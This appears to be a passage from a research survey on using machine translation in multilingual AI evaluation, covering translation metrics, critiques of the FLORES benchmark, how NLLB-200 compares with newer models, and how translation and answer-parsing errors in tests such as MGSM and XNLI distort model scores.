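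The SSA-COMET tests all covered translation *into* African languages, the direction in which test questions are translated. Translate-then-score works in the opposite direction, where metrics do somewhat better. *Omnilingual MT* compared metrics with human ratings in 144 translation directions. Without a reference translation, the best correlation was 0.52 from low-resource into high-resource languages, 0.47 from high-resource into low-resource languages, and 0.62 between two high-resource languages.

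One easily fixed cause of these failures is that metrics often don't detect when a translation is in the wrong language. Meta's team multiplied each score by a language-identification program's confidence that the text was in the right language, which raised BLASER 3's average correlation from 0.47 to 0.52.

Some evidence suggests that metrics aren't always more reliable for languages with more resources. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), four metrics had an average correlation with native speakers' ratings of 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and only 0.09 in Chinese. This may be because a correlation depends on how much the translations vary in quality. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of ancient Greek medical texts, found that metrics could separate good translations from disastrous ones but couldn't rank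 the good ones. If most Chinese translations are good, a metric has little variation to predict.

The same problem affects human raters. Li and colleagues left Zulu out of their test set because their two raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.11. But the Zulu translations generally scored well, so the raters may have had few clear differences to agree on.

### FLORES and its critics

Developers usually test how well a system translates low-resource languages on FLORES-200 or its successor, FLORES+. To build FLORES-200, Meta's NLLB project had professionals translate about 3,000 English sentences into 200 languages. The sentences came from Wikinews, Wikijunior (books for children) and the travel guide Wikivoyage. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) reports that FLORES+ has 2,009 sentences, 997 for development and 1,012 for testing. Because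 every language has the same sentences, developers can compare thousands of language pairs.

The makers of FLORES set a quality standard of 90% for its translations. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, had one native speaker per language check the first 50 development sentences in Asante Twi (Ghana), Japanese, Jinghpaw (mainly northern Myanmar) and South Azerbaijani:

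| Language | Fully correct (of 50) | Critical errors (of 50) | Quality score, counting sentences | Quality score, counting errors per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70% | 94% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64% | 86% |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40% | 71% |

Taguchi and colleagues could not determine exactly how FLORES calculated quality for its 90% standard, so they devised both quality scores themselves. Asante Twi passes on one score and fails on the other, so the claim that translations fall below the standard is less certain for Twi. Each language had only one annotator, so the error counts also partly reflect personal preference. For example, the South Azerbaijani annotator found spelling errors in 29 sentences and repeatedly complained about a missing invisible character that separates certain letters, but writers of the language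 vary in whether they use it.

The Jinghpaw result is much harder to dismiss. The annotator marked 22 of the 50 sentences as mistranslated and 20 as missing information. One sentence, about police asking protesters to move back onto the pavement, was translated as people being told to organise the houses that blocked the way. A system that translated this sentence correctly would lose points when scored against that reference.

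The annotators also blamed the English originals. Jinghpaw has no accepted word for a "pit stop" in motor racing. It also has no native word for "spring", because Kachin State, where people speak it, doesn't have four seasons.

The study's test of copied names is less convincing. The team used GPT-4o to extract the names of people, places and organisations from each English sentence, added 50 copies of the word "dummy" to avoid the brevity penalty, and scored the result as a translation. The average BLEU was 0.29, which the paper treats as a sign that FLORES+ rewards copying. But this score is negligible, because it must be on a scale of 0 to 100. A score of 0.29 out of 1 would be impossible with so many filler words. The filler also lowers the score, so the test doesn't show how many points names contribute to the score of a real translation.

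The experiment on subject matter has more practical importance. Taguchi and colleagues gave NLLB models further training on Jinghpaw folktales, cultural narratives, dictionary examples and filtered web text, then tested them on translation into English. These are the BLEU scores for the 600-million-parameter model:

| Test set | Original NLLB | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | 12.8 | 6.9 |
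| Folktales and narratives | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| Everyday dialogues | 17.4 | 23.4 |

An evaluator who used FLORES+ to choose between the two models would pick the one that is worse at stories and conversation. The improvement on folktales is unsurprising because the training data came from the same collection. The dialogues are a fairer test, but there are only 222 of them, and the same linguist compiled all the Jinghpaw material except the web text.

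BOUQuET, another test set from Meta (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, *BOUQuET*, 2025), avoids some of these problems, though it predates the critique by six months. Linguists wrote its paragraphs from scratch in languages such as French, Hindi and Indonesian, covering eight kinds of text, including dialogue, social media posts and opinion pieces. They also added notes on context for translators, who can work from a language other than English. *Omnilingual MT* reports that BOUQuET now covers 275 languages and that agencies that worked only from English delivered poorer translations.

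BOUQuET is closer to chatbot conversations than FLORES+ is, but its translations into small languages still come mostly from commercial agencies, and better source texts don't guarantee good references. Before relying on a dataset in a given language, an evaluator can have a native speaker check 50 sentences, as in the Jinghpaw audit, to find out whether it is usable.

### How well software finds individual errors

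To repair a translated test, an evaluator needs to know which items are wrong and where. Some tools mark error spans as an MQM annotator would. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared five of these tools with professional translators on 225 benchmark items that the translation service DeepL had translated from English, with 25 items in each of nine languages, including German, French, Estonian and Lithuanian.

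A tool's span counted as a match if its overlap with a translator's span covered at least 80% of the shorter span. Precision is the share of the tool's spans that match, and recall is the share of the translators' spans that the tool finds. *Span F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Tool | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| xCOMET-XXL (a learned metric that marks errors) | 0.32 | 0.28 |
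| Mistral-Large | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| LLaMA-4 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

These figures imply a precision of about 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and 0.25 for xCOMET-XXL. If the translators had marked 50 errors, GPT-5.2 would flag about 30 spans, correctly identifying 22 of the errors and missing the other 28. Its flags are therefore a good guide to where a human translator should look first, but a translation with no flags may still be wrong. About three out of four xCOMET-XXL flags would not match any error the translators had marked.

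The scores probably understate how useful the tools are to an evaluator choosing items to recheck, who doesn't need exact boundaries. A tool that finds the right sentence but marks too many words gets no credit if it includes too little of the translator's span. Only one translator worked on each language, so nobody knows how closely two professionals would have agreed.

Counting flags is a poor way to compare languages, since GPT-5.2's F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages. Some of that range is due to chance, because each language had only 25 items. The study also included no African or Asian languages, on which other evidence suggests the tools would do worse.

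Translation errors can be especially easy to overlook in items about values. In one French item, the answer "Wrong" to a question about morality was translated as "Faux", which means "false", turning a moral judgment into a factual one. Thellmann and colleagues inspected a small sample by hand and found that GPT-5.2 sometimes missed subtle differences in meaning. A bilingual reader should therefore also check the unflagged items when they concern values.

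## How well NLLB and newer systems translate low-resource languages

NLLB-200 translates some low-resource languages, such as Swahili, fairly well and others, such as Wolof, much less reliably. By 2026 the best general language models translated better than NLLB-200 in most of the languages where researchers had compared the two. Evaluators still used NLLB-200 that autumn because they could download it, it never changed, and it didn't refuse to translate toxic text. Its main weakness for scoring chatbot answers is that it works best on one sentence at a time.

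### How Meta built NLLB-200

A translation model learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. Most of the 202 languages Meta wanted to cover had few such pairs. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team got more. Professional translators wrote a small starter set in 39 languages. Far more pairs came from *mining* the web. The team trained a program to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar numbers in any language. They then searched web text for the closest matches and treated them as translations.

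The team also used *back-translation*. They took text that people had written in, say, Igbo, machine-translated it into English, and trained the model to produce the original Igbo from the English.

The model soon began to memorise the sentence pairs of languages with very little data, so the team added those languages late in training. In trials, this raised the average chrF++ score for translating very low-resource languages into English from 52.5 to 55.6.

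The full NLLB-200 is a *mixture-of-experts* model with 54.5 billion parameters. Some of its layers contain 128 sub-networks ("experts"), and the model sends each piece of text through only a few of them, so it needs about as much computation as an ordinary model with 3.3 billion parameters. But a computer still has to hold all 54.5 billion parameters in memory, which takes about 109 gigabytes at the usual precision, compared with less than 7 for a 3.3-billion-parameter model.

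Evaluators therefore usually run one of the four smaller models that Meta released alongside the full model. Meta trained two of them, with 3.3 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, directly on the sentence pairs. The other two, with 1.3 billion and 600 million parameters, are *distilled*, meaning they learned to imitate the full model. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* found the distilled 1.3-billion-parameter model slightly better on Esperanto than the directly trained one of the same size.

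The smaller NLLB models translate less well than the full one. Professional translators rated translations of 1,012 FLORES sentences in 51 directions on the five-point XSTS scale. The full model averaged 4.22, and a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on the same data averaged 3.66. The 4.22 average is therefore not evidence of translation quality in evaluations that use the smaller model.

| Direction | Directions tested | Full model's average | Lead over the 3.3-billion model |
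|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | 7 | 4.09 | 0.25 |
| Out of English | 26 | 4.33 | 0.44 |
| Between other languages | 18 | 4.12 | 0.76 |

The loss is smallest for translation into English, the direction used in translate-then-score, but seven directions are weak evidence for this. The two models differed widely in directions including English into Scottish Gaelic and Russian into Tajik.

### Quality by language and direction

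Automatic scores cover many more languages than the human ratings do. Here are the full model's average chrF++ scores on FLORES-200. Meta counts a language as very low-resource if it had fewer than 100,000 sentence pairs in Meta's data set.

| Direction | High-resource | All low-resource | Very low-resource | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | 63.5 | 54.5 | 54.4 | 56.8 |
| Out of English | 54.9 | 41.9 | 39.5 | 45.3 |

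The chrF++ scores in the first row are much higher than those in the second, but human raters scored translation out of English slightly higher than translation into English. The raters covered only a few of the languages, and chrF++ scores for output in different languages aren't strictly comparable. Comparisons within the first row are safer because the output is always English.

Averages over groups of languages hide most of the variation. Costa-jussà and colleagues compared NLLB-200 with earlier systems on 20 African and Indian languages. These are its scores for ten of them, including the best and worst in each direction:

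| Language | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 66.6 | 53.3 |
| Swahili | 66.1 | 58.6 |
| Zulu | 61.5 | 53.3 |
| Assamese | 57.8 | 35.9 |
| Hausa | 57.3 | 53.5 |
| Igbo | 54.4 | 41.4 |
| Luganda | 46.7 | 39.8 |
| Yoruba | 46.3 | 25.5 |
| Luo | 43.7 | 38.5 |
| Wolof | 41.2 | 29.7 |

The chrF++ scores span 25 points into English, from Gujarati (highest) to Wolof (lowest), and 33 points out of English, from Swahili (highest) to Yoruba (lowest). Yoruba spelling uses many accent marks, and chrF++ counts a letter with a missing mark as wrong, which may explain some of its low score. An evaluator who uses NLLB-200 to compare Gujarati and Wolof answers is comparing good translations with poor ones. The Igbo score is well below the Swahili one, and in Nawal and colleagues' study the share of answers labelled harmful rose more after translation from Igbo than from Swahili, but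 two languages are too few to establish a link.

An evaluator can't use FLORES scores to predict quality on other kinds of text. On African news articles, NLLB-200 scored 54.4 from Luganda into English and 37.9 from Hausa, although Hausa scored higher than Luganda on FLORES. A different model with extra training on that news collection reached only 40.2 for Hausa, so flaws in the test's own Hausa translations may partly explain the low scores.

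### How newer systems compare

Early chatbots rarely translated low-resource languages better than NLLB-200 did. *Nsanku* (2026), a study of Ghanaian languages, cites a test in which ChatGPT outperformed NLLB-200 in 47% of high-resource languages but only 6% of low-resource ones.

By 2025 the position had changed, at least for the strongest models. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report the results of an annual competition in which human raters score translations from 0 to 100. The 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 reached the human rating stage in three languages, all translated from English:

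| Into | NLLB-200 | Claude 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 75.6 | 83.2 | 82.8 | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 53.5 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 94.2 | 88.7 |
| Icelandic | 24.1 | 47.8 | 68.0 | 77.6 | 87.5 |

NLLB-200 came closest to the leaders in Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal that is the lowest-resource of the three. It scored nearly as high there as DeepSeek-V3 (77.3), a model about 200 times its size, and far above Google's open model Gemma 3 27B (56.0). The test probably understates what NLLB-200 can do, because the organisers chose difficult texts and gave the systems whole documents or paragraphs. An evaluator can split the text into sentences first.

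The competition also included Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, where Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 9.8 out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues call the translations largely unusable and note that systems often wrote Swahili instead. But the human translation scored only 9.6, and the raters barely agreed (a correlation of 0.17), so the scores are weak evidence of which system is better.

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (September 2026) compares newer models with NLLB-200 across more languages, using English questions and answers translated into up to 40 languages. In blind comparisons, GPT-5.4 preferred GPT-5.2-chat's translations to NLLB-200's 94.8% of the time. OpenAI makes both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2-chat, which could have tilted the result, but DeepSeek-V3 also won 88.9% of its comparisons with NLLB-200. GPT-5.4 may also favour the fluent style of other language models, and the percentages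 don't measure how much better the preferred translations were.

#### Open models across hundreds of languages

Meta's own successor to NLLB-200 comes in two versions. OMT-LLaMA is a language model with extra training in translation, and OMT-NLLB keeps a design closer to the original. *Omnilingual MT* compared them with other open models on FLORES+ and on BOUQuET. These are the chrF++ scores into English:

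| System | BOUQuET, low-resource | BOUQuET, very low-resource | FLORES+, low-resource | FLORES+, very low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 38.7 | 27.6 | 50.6 | 48.3 |
| OMT-NLLB | 37.4 | 28.4 | 54.6 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 34.8 | 27.4 | – | 48.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.6 | 25.4 | 42.9 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 33.3 | 26.2 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| NLLB-200 | 32.1 | 25.5 | 50.9 | 49.3 |

On FLORES+, NLLB-200 clearly beats the much larger GPT-OSS and Llama models. On BOUQuET it has no such lead, partly because that test includes languages NLLB-200 doesn't support. For those, Meta's team labeled the text as a related language. NLLB-200's developers also used its FLORES scores to guide their design choices, which may have tuned it to that kind of text.

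OMT-LLaMA was the best system on BOUQuET for translation from English into low-resource languages, scoring 30.8 against 24.6 for NLLB-200. Google's TranslateGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with extra training in translation, scored 22.1. In the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google found consistent gains over Gemma 3 on 55 language pairs. But across Meta's much wider range of languages, Gemma 3 was slightly ahead of TranslateGemma on both tests.

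NLLB-200's successors improve mostly on languages that NLLB-200 translated very badly. Meta used an automatic metric to estimate human ratings of translations for Bible text in 1,560 languages. OMT-LLaMA reached 2.5 out of 5 in 440 languages, compared with 221 for NLLB-200. At roughly that score, most translations keep the core meaning. Both systems reached the stricter level of 3.5 in about 130 languages. Translations for many of the added languages are therefore good enough for getting the gist of an answer but risky for judging what it says about a moral question.

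#### The newest language models

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a November report from the Chinese company Tencent, compares its own translation models with current language models. One test covers translation between English and 64 lower-resource languages, in both directions. NLLB-200 isn't among the systems compared. Both scores come from LLM judges that saw a human reference, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| System | TransRubric | GEMBA |
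|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96.6 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9 | 89.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1 | 89.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8 | 88.1 |
| Hy-MT3 30B | 92.7 | 87.2 |
| Hy-MT3 7B | 90.4 | 85.4 |
| Microsoft Translator | 79.4 | 78.4 |

(The first five ran in "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons before it answers.)

DeepSeek's first place on TransRubric is doubtful because the score averages ratings from a DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge. GEMBA used an OpenAI judge, which ranked Claude first and OpenAI's own model below the other four language models. The differences among the five language models are too small to justify choosing one over another. Microsoft Translator trails them by a much larger margin on both scales.

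The ranking of systems changes for other languages. Between Mandarin and five languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, DeepSeek led on TransRubric and GPT-6.1 Sol led on GEMBA. In *M-GATE*'s round-trip tests, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.86 in Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.77. In Fijian, GPT-5.4 led with 0.68, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.36 in its thinking mode. The same two models were much closer in Maltese, at 0.91 and 0.86. The choice of system therefore matters much more for some languages than for others, and an overall average won't show which ones.

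Some languages still have no good system. *Ibom NLP* (2025) tested four languages of Akwa Ibom State in Nigeria. Even after extra training on them, NLLB-200 averaged 28.0 chrF++, and the best Gemini result was 30.2. NLLB-200 can also perform poorly on languages it officially supports. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) reports that a distilled NLLB-200 scored 10.4 for Tunisian Arabic, which it supports, and 26.8 for Konkani, which it doesn't. Hermes, an open language model, scored 24.3 for Tunisian Arabic after seeing a few examples.

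If an evaluator has some translated sentences in a low-resource language, a language model can use them directly as examples. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) describes a system that searches a collection of translated sentences for those most similar to the sentence to be translated and includes them as examples in Gemini's prompt. An earlier version of the system won a competition covering five Indigenous languages of the Americas.

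### Why evaluators kept using NLLB-200

An evaluator who downloads NLLB-200 can run exactly the same model years later, whereas the provider of a hosted service may change or retire its model. *Precision over Scale* (2026), which tests translation from Polish into Silesian, therefore gives the dates of its Google Translate runs, April and May 2026. Open weights also let people adapt NLLB-200 to a language. *Climbing the Ladder* (October 2026) reports that, after extra training on Sicilian, the model scored 10.7 BLEU points higher than an older system when translating Sicilian into English.

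Other systems now share these advantages. Tencent has released Hy-MT3, and Gemma's weights are open too. An evaluator can also save and publish the translations so that others can score them again even if the translation system becomes unavailable.

Low cost was once a stronger reason to use NLLB. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues, 2024) used the 600-million and 3.3-billion-parameter models to translate four test sets into 198 languages, which would be far too expensive with human translators. Language models have since become cheap as well. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) projected that translating 2,113 test items into 11 languages with GPT-5-mini would cost $97, or about 0.4 cents per translation. At that rate, translating the same items into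 198 languages would cost around $1,750.

NLLB-200 still has the advantage that it does not refuse requests, because it was trained only to translate. Language models also fail in other ways. In the two most troublesome test sets, Al Sahili and colleagues found that 978 of 6,820 translations (14%) failed the first automatic checks because of problems such as broken formatting and missing parts of conversations. After several rounds of repair, only four translations were still missing. In a separate audit, 1.2% of items had passed the format checks even though their content was still in English.

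### What sentence-by-sentence translation loses

Meta trained NLLB-200 on inputs of at most 512 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and a long chatbot answer can exceed that limit. Evaluators therefore usually split an answer into sentences, translate each one separately, and join the results.

Splitting a text into sentences removes context that some of them need. Suppose a Swahili answer about arranged marriage describes a daughter and her father, and the next sentence is "Alikataa", which can mean "he refused" or "she refused" because Swahili doesn't mark the difference. A translator that sees only this sentence has to guess. If the daughter refused and it guesses "he", the English answer attributes the refusal to her father. The English is still fluent, so a scorer has no sign of the error.

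Translating whole paragraphs with NLLB-200 avoids splitting them into sentences. But most of the model's training examples were single sentences, so it may stop after the first sentence of a paragraph or repeat a phrase until it reaches the output length limit.

Newer translation models also omit text, though the latest do so less often. Tencent found omissions or additions in 21.2% of 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model. *Hy-MT3* reports a 74% reduction with the new model, which leaves errors of this kind in about 5.5% of translations.

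Informal language is another weak point. Costa-jussà and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB-200 on 2,000 sentences from each of four kinds of text. Its average chrF++ score rose by 7.7 points for chat but only 3.1 for news, which suggests the original model was less prepared for chat than for news. Slang in a low-resource language is probably harder still, since text mined from the web contains little of it.

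Code and formatting cause trouble because an evaluator can't instruct NLLB-200 to leave a Python function or a web link unchanged. The model receives only the text and two language labels, so the evaluator has to remove code before translation and put it back afterwards.

NLLB-200 can also add toxic words that aren't in the source. Costa-jussà and colleagues used word lists to check for this and found possible added toxicity in 0.27% of translations into English and 0.80% of those out of English, though some of these may be false alarms. A rate of 0.27% is too small to matter in most evaluations, but the rate could be higher for arguments or insults, which are rare in FLORES.

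### Choosing a system

A strong language model is the best default for translating ordinary chatbot answers in a language that current models handle well, because it can translate the whole answer at once. An open model is safer for toxic answers, or when other researchers must be able to rerun the translation. NLLB-200 is the best-documented choice, but Hy-MT3 is worth testing first in the 102 languages it supports because it accepts more context.

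A study that compares languages needs a system that translates all of them acceptably. A translator that scores 80 in each of five languages is a better choice than one that scores 95 in four and 50 in the fifth, even though the second has the higher average. Published scores can narrow the list of systems. Speakers of the lowest-scoring languages should then check translations of the evaluator's own material.

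| System | Coverage | Quality on low-resource languages | Reproducibility | Context length | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (3.3 billion) | 202 languages | Uneven; usually behind the best language models | Fixed, downloadable model | Best with single sentences; trained on up to 512 tokens | None expected |
| Omnilingual MT | About 1,600 languages in, over 1,000 out | Best open system in Meta's tests; many languages only passable | Good if the evaluator can obtain the weights | Test on long answers | Test on toxic text |
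| Hy-MT3 (7 or 30 billion) | 102 languages | Close to the best language models in Tencent's test | Fixed, downloadable model | Paragraphs and longer | Test on toxic text |
| Hosted language model (Claude, GPT, Gemini) | No fixed list | Usually the best, but varies by language | Provider may change or retire it; save the translations | Whole answers | Possible; count them |
| Hosted translation service (Google, Microsoft) | Provider's published list | Microsoft well behind the best language models in Tencent's test | Provider may change it; record the dates | Accepts long text | Rare |

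## How translation errors in test questions change scores

Even a good translation system mistranslates some test questions, and a model can lose points on them without making a mistake. An error may have no effect on the score, or it may cause a correct answer to be marked wrong if the translated question has a different correct answer from the original. Researchers have measured the total effect on scores by correcting a test and running the models again, and by comparing models' scores on questions with and without errors.

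### A mathematics test with altered questions

MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) consists of 250 English word problems and their translations into ten languages. Professional translators wrote the translations, so the errors in them are human. Developers often use MGSM to show how well a new model works in languages other than English.

*Mind the Gap... or Not?*, a 2025 paper from Google, ran 11 models on the test. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, and the other ten models also did worse in French, by 5.6 to 15.2 points. This was surprising because models have far more French than Swahili to learn from, yet GPT-5 scored 95.2% in Swahili. A gap that appears in every model can come from faulty questions rather than from the models' abilities.

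In the German version, a mistranslation changes the correct answer to one problem. In English, a glass costs $5, "but every second glass costs only 60% of the price". "Every second glass" is translated as "jedes weitere Glas", which means "each additional glass". Sixteen glasses therefore cost $64 in English (eight at $5 and eight at $3) but $50 in German (one at $5 and 15 at $3). A model that solves the German problem correctly gets no credit, because the expected answer is still 64.

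The team found other errors of this kind:

| English original | What the German says |
|---|---|
| How many girls are not in the girl scouts? | How many girls are in the girl scouts? |
| He rounds his prices to the nearest dollar. | He rounds his prices up to the next dollar. |
| An orange costs 5 less than a watermelon. | An orange costs 5 times less than a watermelon. |
| On Tuesday he walked 6 times as far as on Monday. | On Thursday he walked 6 times as far as on Monday. |

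Most models still solved the last problem, apparently by treating "Thursday" as a mistake for "Tuesday". The team found that error only by reading the question.

To find the rest, they looked for translated questions that most of the strong models got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated these again from English and checked that no facts had changed. If the models still failed, the team repeated the process or reworded the English. They changed 22 of the 250 English questions, mostly because the wording was ambiguous. One asked how long it would take to peel and cut some potatoes without saying whether the answer should be in minutes or seconds.

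This method is somewhat circular. It revises the questions that models fail until the models can solve them, so scores were almost bound to rise. If a French question was correct but harder for a model than the English one, the procedure may have reworded it until it was easy, so the corrected test could hide a small real gap. But the German glass problem was clearly not a fair test of German, and errors like that one account for many of the original failures.

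### Errors in reading the answers

After all the corrections, GPT-5 scored 98.4% in French, up 18.4 points. More than half of that increase had nothing to do with translation.

The original scoring script, taken from the data science site Kaggle, searched for the word "Réponse" ("answer") and took the last number after it. It deleted commas and read a full stop as a decimal point, which is right for English. But a French answer of 2.000 can mean two thousand, and the script turned it into 2. It also turned a price of 18,00 into 1800.

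The team's new script takes the last number in the response and handles both kinds of separator. It raised GPT-5's French score from 80.0% to 90.0%, and correcting the questions added another 8.4 points. The English score rose too, to 99.6%, and the gap between the languages shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions out of 250. The order of the repairs made little difference. Correcting the questions first added 8.0 points, and the new script then added 10.4.

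The paper attributes the 10 points to number formats, but the new script also accepts answers without the word "Réponse", so a few of the points may have come from that. The script works on MGSM because every correct answer there is a whole number, but it would misread decimal commas, turning 18,5 into 185.

GPT-5 in French is the most dramatic case among the closed models. The two repairs contributed very differently elsewhere:

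| Model and language | Original score | New script | New script and corrected questions | Gap to English before | Gap to English after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 98.4 | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5, German | 93.6 | 93.6 | 99.6 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, Swahili | 95.2 | 95.2 | 98.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, French | 88.4 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 10.4 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, French | 91.2 | 91.2 | 98.8 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
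| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 53.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 81.2 | 22.0 | 18.4 |

In German and Swahili, all of GPT-5's improvement came from the corrected questions. Gemma scored low in Bengali almost entirely because it often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the old scoring script didn't convert.

DeepSeek-V3 gained nothing from the new script in French, presumably because it already wrote numbers in a form the old script could parse. The old script therefore distorted comparisons between models as well as between languages. It ranked GPT-5 tenth out of 11 in French, behind the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. The new script alone moved GPT-5 to joint sixth.

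Evaluators should check how they extract answers in each language before they look for translation errors. This takes little effort because they can run a new script on answers they have already saved. Tests outside mathematics need this check too. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) reports an audit of IndicIFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions in Indian languages. The audit found errors in the programs that check the answers, but not in the questions.

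In the last row of the table, GPT-OSS 20B still scored 18.4 points lower in Swahili than in English after both repairs, so most of its original gap seems to have been real and not caused by errors in the test. The strongest models may have gaps too, but MGSM can no longer measure them because these models score between 98% and 100% in every language. Models may also have seen the English problems during training, which would raise their English scores for reasons unrelated to language ability.

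### Earlier evidence from Spanish, Hindi and Urdu

Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024), in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, had already traced individual failures to translation. They took 1,194 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and translated them into Spanish with Microsoft's Azure Translator and with ChatGPT. Then they looked at the questions that GPT-4 answered correctly in English but not in Spanish:

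| Translator | Right in English, wrong in Spanish | Translation errors among these | Right after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Translator | 69 | 59 | 34 |
| ChatGPT | 57 | 25 | 16 |

In one question, the correct answer was the English painter John Constable. Azure translated his name as "Juan Alguacil", as if "constable" were his job, and GPT-4 picked Joshua Reynolds.

Correcting Azure's translations fixed about half of the failures. But GPT-4 still got 25 of the 59 faulty questions wrong after the experts corrected them, so an error in a failed question didn't necessarily cause the failure. GPT-4 may also have gotten some of the other 34 right by luck, since it doesn't always give the same answer twice.

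XNLI, like MGSM, contains errors made by human translators. Each item in this widely used test is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Professionals translated the sentences from English, and each translated pair kept its English label. If a translation changes the relationship between the sentences, that label becomes wrong. In one Urdu item, "a pretty scary day" was mistranslated as a beautiful day, so it no longer contradicted "a relaxing day".

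In *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) asked native speakers to label 200 items in each of three languages without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones for 90.5% of the English items, 66.5% of the professionally translated Hindi items and 60% of the professionally translated Urdu items. When they repeated the exercise with Google Translate's versions, the match rose to 80% for Hindi and 71% for Urdu.

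The paper also estimates how much these errors inflate the gap between languages. A model called XLM-R scored 14.5 points lower on the human-translated Swahili test than on the English test. The gap was 10.3 points when Google Translate produced the Swahili instead, so about four of the 14.5 points may come from poor human translation. That estimate could be too high, because literal machine translations may be easier for a model trained on English examples. The gap fell to 3.8 points when the researchers machine-translated the English questions into Swahili and back, but this result is weak evidence about XLM-R's Swahili because the model was then reading English.

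Error rates vary a great deal from test to test. For *P-MMEval* (2024), a set of multilingual tests, professional translators reviewed items that GPT-4o had translated. They changed 82.5% of the items in the worst data set, though some changes only adapted the vocabulary to local usage. In *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues (2025) corrected French and Telugu tests by hand, and some models' scores changed by almost 10%.

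Questions that weren't translated can also contain errors that change scores. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* describes the cleaning of MILU, whose questions came from online sources in Indian languages. Accuracy changed most in the languages whose questions had needed the most cleaning.

### What an average error costs

Correcting every question takes a lot of work, even with automatic retranslation methods such as those in *Recovered in Translation* (2026). Thellmann and colleagues instead estimated the effect of errors statistically. They used 651 translated items from EU20, a collection of five English tests that DeepL had translated into 20 official EU languages. The items came from three of the tests: MMLU, GSM8K (the source of MGSM's problems) and ARC (school science questions). Eight open models, including Gemma 3 27B and Aya Expanse 32B, gave 4,993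 answers.

Comparing accuracy on faulty and clean items directly would be misleading. A long, complicated question gives the translator more chances to make an error, and models are more likely to fail it even in English. The team therefore recorded whether each model had solved the English original, and included that in a logistic regression:

Pr(correct in translation) = σ(β_T·T + β_S·S + β_E·E + C)

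*T* is 1 if the translation has at least one error and 0 if it has none. *S* is 1 if the English original has a fault, such as a contradiction. *E* is 1 if the same model answered the English version correctly. *C* adjusts for differences in difficulty between languages and tests, and in ability between models. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the total into a probability. The coefficient β_T measures how much less likely a correct answer is when the translation has an error and the other terms stay the same.

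The team used software to mark the errors, and ran the analysis separately for each tool because the tools agree only partly with human translators. This is the estimated change in accuracy when an item has an error, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Tool that marked the errors | All items | Items the model solved in English |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-4 | −7.5 (−12.5 to −2.7) | −10.7 (−16.6 to −4.9) |
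| GPT-5.2 | −6.8 (−10.6 to −3.1) | −9.0 (−13.4 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6.7 (−10.4 to −3.2) | −9.6 (−14.1 to −5.5) |
| Mistral-Large | −5.6 (−9.5 to −1.7) | −6.1 (−10.3 to −1.9) |
| xCOMET-XXL | −4.6 (−9.1 to 0.0) | −6.2 (−10.9 to −1.6) |

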